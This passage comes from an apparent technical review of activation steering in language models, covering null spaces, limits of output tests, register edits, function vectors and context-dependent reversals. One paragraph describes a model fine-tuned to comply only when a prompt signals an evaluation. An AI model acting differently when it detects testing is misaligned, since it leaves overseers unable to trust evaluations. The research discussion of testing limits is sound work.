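$$o(h + \alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. $J$, the Jacobian, is a table that lists how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Now suppose the logits don't respond at all to some direction $v_0$, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then for any number $\beta$,

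$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv$$

and infinitely many different vectors have the same effect as $v$. The directions with no effect make up the null space of $J$. Its dimension is the length of the activation minus the rank of $J$, which is the number of independent directions that do affect the logits.

The algebra is correct for a single $J$, but $J$ depends on the prompt. For example, in a model with a two-number activation and one output, $J$ might be $[1, 0]$ in one setting, so the output does not depend on the second number. Adding the vector $(1, 0)$ or the vector $(1, 3)$ to the activation then raises the output by 1, and no test of outputs in this setting can tell the two vectors apart. In a second setting, $J$ might be $[1, 0.5]$. The first vector would still raise the output by 1, but the second would raise it by 2.5. If $J$ were $[1, -0.5]$ instead, the second vector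 would lower the output by 0.5.

For two vectors to match on every prompt, their difference must lie in the null space of every prompt's $J$. Venkatesh and Kurapath assert that a large shared null space exists because the weights determine it, but they don't measure it. If they are right, the two vectors will also match in new situations, so this kind of non-identifiability is harmless there. The problem is directions that have no effect in the tested settings but do have an effect in another one.

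### Does an inert direction stay inert?

A language model has tens of thousands of logits but only a few thousand numbers in each activation, so these sizes alone don't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume low rank and cite *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (2019) in support, but that paper is about how networks learn and generalise, not how a language model's logits respond to its activations.

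Better evidence comes from *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), which computed how each layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input. Across all 32 layers combined, the response was concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions, so most small changes to the first layer's input barely affect the last layer's output. But within a typical layer, the strongest response was between a hundred and a million times the weakest, so even the weakest directions kept some influence. The measurements used single tokens of Wikipedia text without surrounding context, so they don't show which directions stay weak in a long conversation.

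The response seems to change with the prompt, at least in the middle of the model. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared the strongest directions of each layer's response across prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 when they match perfectly. For arbitrary prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. Even for prompts about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, so the response is far from constant across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues still consider it similar enough to design useful edits from one fixed approximation, and their steering results support this.

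### The experiments on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 pairs of prompts each, and steered at the middle layer. Then they added a random vector at right angles to $v$ and used classifiers to score the text for each trait. They compared the two edits using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

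Across ten random directions per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. How strongly this supports the claim depends on the length of $v$, which the paper doesn't give. The random vectors all had length 1. If $v$ has length 10, adding one of them turns it by less than six degrees, so the text shouldn't be expected to change much. If $v$ has length 1, adding one turns it by 45 degrees, and the small differences would be much stronger support. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, three of the ten averages were above the 0.2 threshold.

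A separate test did use perturbations of the same length as $v$, and it measured logits instead of trait scores. The table shows how far adding $v$ to an unsteered model moved the logits, and how far adding the perturbation to $v$ then moved them.

| Trait | Qwen, adding $v$ | Qwen, adding the perturbation | Llama, adding $v$ | Llama, adding the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
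| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The perturbations moved Qwen's logits about as far as steering did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far, so they did affect the models' outputs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as evidence of equivalence because they compare the perturbation with a larger change, replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. For Qwen, the perturbation moved the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to $v$, so the replacement changes the edit by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $v$, while the perturbation changes it by the length of $v$. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$,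 or 0.71, so the difference in length is enough to explain Qwen's ratios. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are lower because $v$ moves its logits more than a random vector does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath use an analogy to explain how the trait scores could stay similar when the logits moved this much. They compare steering to a steady wind and the perturbation to turbulence, which can carry as much energy without blowing in any particular direction. This is plausible, because a random push changes the odds of many words without making the text consistently more or less formal. But it would make the two vectors equivalent only in their effect on formality, while the paper's own definition requires identical outputs, and these outputs were different.

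Another experiment compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. The two vectors in each pair pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The similarity was lowest for sentiment in Llama, at −0.54, and the scores there differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

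The edits may look equivalent only because neither changed the scores much at this strength. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since a direction and its reverse account for the same variation. If these vectors had strong effects on the traits, about half of the components should have pushed the wrong way and produced large differences, but all ten differences were small.

### Topic and genre shifts

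In the experiment closest to a change of situation, Venkatesh and Kurapath took vectors from one set of prompts and compared $v$ with its perturbed version on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres. Most differences were small or moderate, and they did not grow dramatically when the topic or genre changed. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the equivalence is a stable property of the model.

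This comparison doesn't show whether steering kept working. If both edits had stopped working in a new genre, the difference between their scores would have been zero.

The largest differences, about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, also appeared on the familiar prompts, so the two edits weren't equivalent for these traits even before the topic changed. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these differences to the classifiers' scores being more variable for these traits. But Cohen's $d$ divides the difference by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would make it smaller. Noise from a small sample could inflate $d$, but with 50 prompts per edit the standard error is about 0.2, less than a third of 0.7. In the earlier test, the average differences for the same two traits were below 0.2, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't explain the discrepancy.

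### Measuring the wrong null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. At the middle layer, they found 59 such directions for Llama and 127 for Qwen, and they treated all the others as having no effect on the output.

With 200 prompts, the count can't exceed 199. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so this method would have classed at least 95% of its directions as inert even if the output responded strongly to every one of them. (The paper's figure for Llama is 94%, but 59 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6%. Its printed percentages match a division by 1,000.)

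More prompts would fix the ceiling, but the method would still measure how activations vary rather than how the output responds to them. If all 200 prompts are in English, a direction that distinguishes Korean from English will hardly vary. The method would classify it as inert, although it could affect the output a great deal when a user writes in Korean. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove the general point with an example in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. In it, the activations' variance along a direction can be made arbitrarily small or large without changing the output's response to that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge not checking whether their null space matches the one in the proof.

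Experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that the size of a vector's component can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. The researchers split vectors for concepts such as particular sports into two parts. The first combined a few directions that, on average, make the model more likely to say particular words, and the second was the remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another. The first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the second.

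This also gives some support to Venkatesh and Kurapath's broader suspicion, because most of each vector could have been different without much effect on the answers. But the model only had to name something in these trials. Claude could still write fluently and parse text when the researchers suppressed the kind of activity that drove these answers, so other activity must support those abilities. A part of a vector that does nothing in a naming test may well affect other tasks.

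The proposition proves that many vectors are equivalent for one prompt if the response is linear and has a null space. The data show that some changes to a vector leave average trait scores about the same. Neither result shows that such vectors would stay equivalent in a new setting.

### What output tests can do

Output tests are most conclusive when they find a failure. For example, a clear failure in Korean refutes the claim that an edit works in English and Korean, even if nobody has looked inside the model.

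When tests find no failures, they still limit how common failures can be. If an edit works in all $n$ of $n$ independent trials, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 successes in a row, the limit is about 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The limit applies only to the kind of conversation the tester sampled. Suppose all 300 trials were short chats, but 10% of real conversations are long and the edit fails in half of those. The true failure rate is then at least 5%, five times the limit. If the tester had drawn the 300 trials from real use, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in a million.

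Testing in more varied settings also helps to narrow down which vector is being used. In the two-number example, one test in the setting $[1, 0]$ can't distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 3)$, but adding a test in the setting $[1, 0.5]$ does. The two results can also be used to predict the effect in some untested settings. For example, the response $[1, 0.2]$ is 60% of the first response plus 40% of the second, so the effect of $(1, 3)$ there must be $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.6$. As long as the linear approximation holds, two vectors that have the same effect in every tested setting will also have the same effect in any new setting whose response is a weighted sum of the tested responses.

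So varied settings are as useful for testing an edit as for fitting one. But outputs alone don't show whether the response in a new setting is a combination of the responses in old ones. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, and the new response could easily depend on some that no test has covered.

Averaging over settings loses much of this information. Suppose the responses $[1, 0.5]$ and $[1, -0.5]$ are equally common. The vector $(1, 3)$ then has an effect of 2.5 in one setting and −0.5 in the other. Its average effect is 1, the same as that of $(1, 0)$, which has an effect of 1 in both settings. Economists' stability tests similarly missed changes that left the averages the same. Ostrow and colleagues define a measure that would detect this problem, called context coherence, which divides the size of the average effect by the average size of the effects. It is 1 for $(1, 0)$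 and 0.67 for $(1, 3)$. They have tried it only on small models trained on artificial data, but anyone testing a steering vector can at least report its effect in each setting separately.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

No finite set of output tests can rule out a failure in a setting it leaves out, because some other edit would pass all the same tests and fail there. For example, if no reading in the tests goes above 3, PSR with its usual strength rule produces exactly the same text as a version whose strength never exceeds 3, however many tests we run. The two edits differ only in a conversation that produces a higher reading.

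Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes the same argument about whole models and adds that a model may respond to signs that it is being tested, so the test itself becomes one of the conditions. To show that this is possible, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. Steering tests could have the same problem if every test question has a recognisable format, such as two lettered options. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are useless, and they are worth running because they find real failures and establish bounds on behaviour in the conditions they cover.

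We can extend the results to untested conditions only by assuming something about how those conditions relate to the tested ones. The assumption might be reasonable. For example, an edit that works in conversations with 10, 20 and 40 exchanges will probably work in one with 30, but it is much less clear that it will work in one with 400.

### Does the vector need to be unique?

Someone who wants a polite chatbot may not care which of many possible vectors makes it polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, and say the limitation they found affects interpretation, not usefulness. A company that keeps sampling its real conversations and sees few failures has good reason to rely on its edit, even if it can't explain why the edit works. Similarly, Marschak's firm could find the best quantity to produce by trial and error as long as the tax stayed the same.

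Researchers who want the vector for one concept need extra assumptions or better data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that, under suitable assumptions, researchers can determine such vectors up to their order and scale. Under weaker assumptions, each learned vector may be a mixture that changes every concept at once. To separate the mixture, researchers then need pairs of examples that differ in only one concept, which are hard to find in ordinary text.

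When conditions change, the choice between equivalent vectors also starts to matter for users. One sensible approach is to prefer the shortest. If the response changes by $\Delta J$, the effect of a vector $v$ changes by $\Delta J\, v$, and for a given $\Delta J$, the upper bound on the size of that change is smaller for a shorter vector. When the response went from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, 0.5]$, the effect of $(1, 0)$ didn't change, while the effect of $(1, 3)$ rose by 1.5.

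But the shortest vector can be the wrong choice. Suppose the edit is meant to imitate a prompt that changes the activation by $(1, 3)$. In the new setting, the prompt's effect rises to 2.5, and an edit along $(1, 0)$ has a much smaller effect. Both vectors get the same score on output tests in the original setting, so those tests can't show which one will match the prompt's effect in the new setting.

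## Does steering act through the mechanism the model itself uses?

Steering can act through the mechanism the model itself uses, but the clearest example comes from a model researchers trained specially for the test. In two ordinary language tasks the same researchers examined, successful steering looked quite different from what a good prompt does at the same layer.

The mechanism that steering acts through affects what happens when conditions change. Suppose a spreadsheet adds 8% tax to a price of 50, for a total of 54. We can raise the total to 64.80 by changing the price to 60 or by typing 64.80 over the total. If the tax then rises to 10%, the spreadsheet with the changed price correctly shows 66, while the one with the typed total still shows 64.80.

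If a steering edit changes a value that the model already computes with, later layers will combine the new value with the rest of the context as they normally do. The edit can still fail if the model's own computation makes mistakes in the new setting. If the edit only makes certain words more likely, it will keep doing so even when different words would fit the context better.

### Editing a value the model computes with

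In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for this difference using a puzzle whose rules they knew exactly. The model reads a series of moves and tracks a position, which consists of one of four cells and a bit that is 0 or 1. Making the same moves in a different order leads to the same cell but can flip the bit, so the model has to follow the moves one at a time. The puzzle has two versions, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that supply their rules for updating the bit.

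Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the cell and the bit after every move. They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the bit, without changing the text:

$$h' = h + P\,(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the average activation for the current position and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the average for the same cell with the other bit. $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions, out of the model's 3,584.

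Suppose the model has written 0 and the next move reverses the bit, so the correct next bit is 1. If an edit changes the model's internal value from 0 to 1, a model that computes from that value should write 0 instead, even though the text hasn't changed. The model followed the edited value 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With control edits in 16 random directions, or in directions at right angles to the chosen ones, it did so only about 2% of the time.

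An edit might get such results by pushing the model towards a particular answer. To check, Shih and colleagues kept the edited position and swapped the next move for one that required the other bit. The model's answer changed with the move, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. An edit that always pushed towards the same bit would have produced no gap.

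The edit could also have carried the next bit itself, since an activation can contain information about what comes next. The researchers tested this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a model's activation on one input with its value from another input. They took the activation from a sequence that had reached the desired position but continued with a different bit from the one now required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and followed the source sequence's next bit in the rest.

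Mistral-7B followed the edited value even more often, in 93% and 94% of cases. The edits also worked when Qwen wrote all its own notes, as long as those notes were correct up to the edited token. The next bit then followed the edit in 66% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the final answer followed it in 72% and 85%, respectively.

Shih and colleagues call the edited value a register. It takes up only one or two directions, but the computation that uses it can be more spread out. In Q8, blocking a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, the strongest single link accounted for 24%, and blocking a set of four removed 69%. Making the edit doesn't require knowing about these links, because the model applies its own rule to the new value.

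This is strong evidence that a small edit can change the value a model computes from. But the register was unusually easy to find, because it holds a letter the model has just written. The edit probably makes later layers treat that letter as a different one. Fine-tuning had also taught the model how to use the letter. In the original model, and in a version trained only on final answers, the same edit left the next bit at chance. The written bit was perfectly readable from those models' activations too, so reading a value from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it the way we want. Politeness and flattery have no single written letter and no known update rule, which makes the equivalent test much harder.

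### A steering vector with a similar effect

Shih and colleagues next steered the Q8 model with a function vector built from the outputs of a few attention heads. The vector produced the intended next bit in 64.3% of held-out cases. Judged by the model's outputs, it might look like a weaker version of the register edit.

Inside the model, the two edits were quite different. The function vector's edit was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine similarity between them was only 0.25. Between 6% and 13% of the squared length of the function vector's edit lay in the register's 16 directions.

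That overlap is small but much larger than chance, since a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in those directions. The function vector's edit is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with it, so it contains about 0.56 of the register edit. The function vector could therefore be working partly as a half-strength register edit, with many other changes added. Steering with the overlapping part removed would show how much the rest contributes. Shih and colleagues also point out that later layers might convert the vector into the register's value.

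The 64.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that guessed the bit at random would be right half the time.

### Transplanting a natural activation

We don't usually know which values a model computes with in ordinary language tasks. Shih and colleagues therefore tested a weaker idea, the correspondence hypothesis, that a function vector works by recreating the activation the model would produce after a good prompt.

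Researchers used prompts with ten worked examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro" and "cat" with "gato" for translation into Spanish. A shuffled version contained the same words but paired them wrongly, so "dog" went with "gato". Steering with a function vector is meant to restore correct translation on the shuffled prompt. If it acts through the mechanism the model itself uses, copying the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also restore correct translation. The function vector should also keep working when it is shortened to the size of the difference between the activations on the two prompts.

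The tests covered one task per model. Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, with the edit at layer 7, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English into Spanish, with the edit at layer 8. For each of 64 new prompts, the researchers measured how much an edit raised the log odds of the right answer over a chosen wrong one. They compared this with the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at the edited layer and every later layer. Copying these activations led both models to prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts.

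| Edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shortened to natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change stretched to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
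| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Both predictions failed. Copying the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain, and the shortened vectors did about as badly. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The edit's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the Spanish function vector was the only one among edits of the same length to have a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the improvement may have had little to do with verbs.

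Making Qwen's vector 77 times shorter reduced its effect from 0.54 to 0.007, exactly as it should if an edit's effect is proportional to its length. This shows only that a small push at layer 7 has a small effect, as we would expect from almost any direction.

The failed transplant may also reflect the choice of layer more than how steering works in general. Shih and colleagues chose layers 7 and 8 because function vectors worked well there. But the attention heads whose outputs make up these vectors are in later layers, 16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama. At layer 7, the last token may not yet have received much information about the task, which would leave little to transplant. The large vector might supply early, and in exaggerated form, something the model normally adds later.

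Other evidence suggests that the layer and token matter. Task vectors are also single-layer transplants, and they often worked when Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for each case. Ye and colleagues found that strong steering vectors come from activations recorded when the model is about to produce the behaviour. Repeating the transplant just after the heads that supply the function vector would test the correspondence hypothesis more fairly.

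The experiments show that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the edited layer. They don't show how common this is, because Shih and colleagues studied only two settings and chose both for how well steering worked in them.

### What the large vectors do

The model might still convert a large, unnatural steering vector into an ordinary task state within a few layers. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it into a lasting state, subtracting it shouldn't undo the effect. The subtraction did undo the effect in all 14 cases they tested, unless they waited until about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama.

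The later layers therefore seem to depend on the vector itself. But natural information can also stay in the residual stream until a late layer reads it, and subtracting it early would remove its effect too. The experiment rules out a quick conversion of the vector but doesn't show whether the late layers handle it as they would natural information.

Another test shows more directly that the vectors don't simply favour correct answers. It kept the task the same but let the prompt decide which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. In Qwen, steering moved the log odds towards label 1 by about 1.4 when label 0 was right and by 0.8 when label 1 was right. In Llama, it had almost no effect when label 0 was right and pushed towards label 0 by about 0.5 when label 1 was right. The push stayed tied to particular labels when their meaning changed, which suggests that steering changes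 the output directly rather than the computation that produces it. However, a vector that meant only "write in Spanish" might not favour either label, so this doesn't rule out every kind of task state.

Steering vectors built in different ways seem to share a mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that different vectors for one behaviour acted through largely the same components, mostly by changing what information attention passes on and hardly by changing which tokens the model attends to. This doesn't show whether prompts also work this way.

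The size of the vectors is a reason for caution, but producing unnatural activations is not a reason in itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce exactly. The same is true of a tiny random edit, because prompts are made of separate tokens and so produce separate points in activation space, and a random edit will almost always land between them. The edited activation may still be very close to one that a prompt could produce.

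How far an edit strays from natural activations is more informative. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" A straight-line edit from one day to another can pass through activations unlike those for any day. Edits along a curve fitted to the model's natural activations gave outputs more like its ordinary ones than straight-line edits did. This supports keeping edits close to natural activations, at least for concepts as orderly as the days of the week.

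### When a direction changes its effect

Even a direction taken from the model's own representations can stop representing what it did before. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They showed the model each question with both answers and scored each answer by how far its activation lay along the direction. The margin is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, summed over all the questions, so it is negative when false answers look more factual overall than true ones.

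Their first direction reversed after a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of wrong answers, so they added opposite-day examples to the fitting data. The new direction stayed reliable under that prompt.

The direction still reversed in other conversations. In one, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the model's activations for false answers about chakras fell on the factual side, and accuracy on those questions dropped from 78% to zero. Answers to unrelated science questions stayed on the correct side. The direction had been fitted on data that covered one way of reversing the model's answers, and it failed when a different kind of conversation reversed them.

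The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the direction's reading on that question switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. Replaying a conversation written by another model caused similar reversals. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 also showed them, while the 4-billion version changed little.

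Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model at the token before its answer, using a direction that normally made it say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same edit made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After a conversation about consciousness, the edit worked roughly as intended. An edit that passes a test in one long conversation can therefore do the opposite of what we want in another.

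The change from a positive effect before a conversation to a negative one after it conflicts with the candidate law by Bigelow and colleagues, in which a steering vector adds the same amount to the log odds in every context.

PSR would also have trouble with such a reversal, because its strength rule can switch the edit off but can't make the strength negative. With a positive overall strength $\alpha$, any edit it makes pushes the same way along $z$. The effect of a real prompt might adapt to the reversal, though an instruction to be factual could also lose its effect after such a conversation.

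The steering result comes from only two conversations, and the one that caused the reversal was extreme. The steering direction was also separate from the one that reversed in the factuality tests, because the researchers measured factuality at the answer and steered just before it. The factuality reversal therefore may not explain why steering reversed.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain how a direction's effect can depend on context, including how it can reverse. For a small edit $v$, the probability of words that express a concept changes by approximately

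$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

As before, $Jv$ is how much the edit changes each token's logit. The vector $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are taken over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. Capacity measures how much the edit affects the output overall. Responsiveness is low when the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment measures whether the edit favours those words over others.

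Suppose the concept's words have a total probability of 10%, which gives a responsiveness of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. With a capacity of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5, the edit raises their probability by 6 percentage points, to 16%. In another context, the same edit might have an alignment of −0.5 and lower their probability from 10% to 4%.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The direction that best promoted a concept varied widely between contexts. As long as the text stayed fluent, steering introduced few new words, and about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%.

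They then restricted each fitted direction to the part of activation space that strongly affects the output. This improved typical steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and made the directions only 3% less accurate at detecting the concept. Much of the information that helps detect a concept therefore seems to have little effect on whether the model expresses it.

A fixed direction probably works better for some behaviours than for others. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that a single direction represents broad changes, such as a different language or output format, more accurately than changes that depend on context, such as how an argument develops. If so, success in steering a model to another language is weak evidence that steering will work for something like tactful disagreement, where the right words depend on what the user has just said.

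### Would imitating a prompt do better?

PSR learns from the changes that a real prompt makes, so it should be less likely to use pushes 77 times their natural size. Heyman and Vandeputte give some indirect evidence that edits fitted this way can work. On the formatting test IFEval, they left the overall strength $\alpha$ untuned at 1. The table shows the percentage of instructions each model followed with PSR trained only to match the prompt's activations.

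| Model | No steering | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers | Real prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 29.3 | 48.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 39.0 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 22.3 | 54.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 85.7 |

One-layer edits achieved 28% to 51% of the prompt's improvement, and all-layer edits achieved 61% to 90%. Both did far better than the failed transplants, but the comparison is loose because PSR edited every token of the response, usually at later layers, and measured instructions followed instead of log odds.

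These results also don't show that PSR uses the same mechanism as the prompt. One-layer PSR relies on later layers to correct its mismatch with the prompt, so an unnatural intervention can still score well in training.

All-layer PSR stays much closer to the natural activations, but this makes it resemble Shih and colleagues' reference edit, which copied natural activations at every remaining layer. Both supply values that the later layers would otherwise have to compute, so their success doesn't show whether the model would compute those values correctly from a single edited activation.

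*DIAL* (2026) distils the effect of instructions into a steering edit and compares this edit with a prompt over ten turns of conversation. The prompt stated the concept only in the first turn, and its concept score fell to 0.64 in later turns. The edit, which acted on every token, maintained the concept better, although it was trained only on single replies. This persistence helps only if the edit's effect doesn't reverse during the conversation.

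Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing a prompt's effect one layer at a time, while leaving the prompt in place everywhere else, to find out what it does in each layer. For example, a researcher could block the prompt's contribution at layer 12, insert a learned edit there, and check whether the later layers continue as before. If they do, the edit is a good substitute for that step of the model's own computation, at least in the contexts tested. Repeating the check in a long conversation or another language would show whether the edit is still a good substitute there.

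A tougher test would ask whether the edited activation supports the same later computations as the prompted one. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, provide a method for this. They save an activation $h$ before choosing the next instruction, then try many instructions $k$ and record the distribution of responses to each, $\sigma_k(h)$. The distance between two activations is

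$$D(h, \hat{h}) = \text{average over } k \text{ of } \mathrm{JS}\big(\sigma_k(h), \sigma_k(\hat{h})\big)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Two activations can lead to the same answer now and still be far apart by this measure if they respond differently to later instructions.

Ma and colleagues used it to study whether different operations, such as comparing facts or reversing a relationship, draw on one shared internal code. In two models, a shared code described the responses more compactly than separate codes did. In a blind test on 16 small networks of known design, their procedure identified 14 correctly but detected a shared code in one of the 12 that had none.

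Researchers could use the same measure to compare PSR with the prompt it imitates. Suppose each has led a model to begin a flattering reply to a user's business plan. The researchers could then ask the model to translate the reply, rate the plan out of ten, or list the plan's three worst flaws. If the edit puts the model in the same state as the prompt does, the responses should match even for instructions not used to fit the edit. An edit that only makes flattering words more likely might match on the translation but differ on the flaws. Testing a difference-in-means vector the same way would show whether imitating the prompt made any difference.

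The most decisive test would use Shih and colleagues' puzzle, because its rules determine the correct response. The prompt could tell the model to treat the current bit as its opposite. Researchers would fit PSR to the effect of that instruction on sequences where only some of the moves follow the edited token, then test it on sequences where the other moves follow. An edit that changed the bit itself should work with the new moves straight away, while one that favoured particular answers should often fail. The model would first need training to follow this instruction, since fine-tuning taught it only to follow moves from a stated starting position.

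## Do known internal mechanisms predict behaviour in new conditions?

Knowing how a model solves a task can help predict which of its answers will be right in new conditions. There is very little evidence on whether it also helps predict when steering will work, although researchers could use the same measurements to find out.

Shih and colleagues could edit the register in their puzzle because they had chosen the rules and trained the model to follow them. With an ordinary model, researchers have to guess what steps it takes and check the guess against its activations.

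### Finding a simple algorithm in a model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the model corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part affects the output as the model predicts. Researchers test this with interchange interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the usual approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the activations for its variables.

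In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this approach on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item's price was between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. An obvious way to solve this task is to check the price against each limit separately and say yes if it passes both.

Suppose the limits are 2 and 6 dollars. We run the model on a price of 1 dollar and replace one part of its activation with the value from a run on 7 dollars. This part seems to hold the result of the lower-limit check.

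| Run | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 dollar | No | Yes | No |
| Price of 7 dollars | Yes | No | No |
| Price of 1 dollar, with the lower-limit check from 7 dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model outputs "no" for both prices, so if it outputs "yes" after the swap, it can't have copied the answer from the other run and must have combined one check from each run.

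The result of a check may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in Alpaca's activations. Wu and colleagues therefore searched for a set of directions that hold it together. If the rows of $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + U^\top U\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

A swap changes only the part of the activation along the chosen directions. Distributed alignment search adjusts these directions to make the model's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of answers that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

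Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the lower-limit check | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Store both checks | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Compare the price with the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Store the two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

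Alpaca therefore seems to check the limits separately. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first just omits the upper-limit check from its stored variables.

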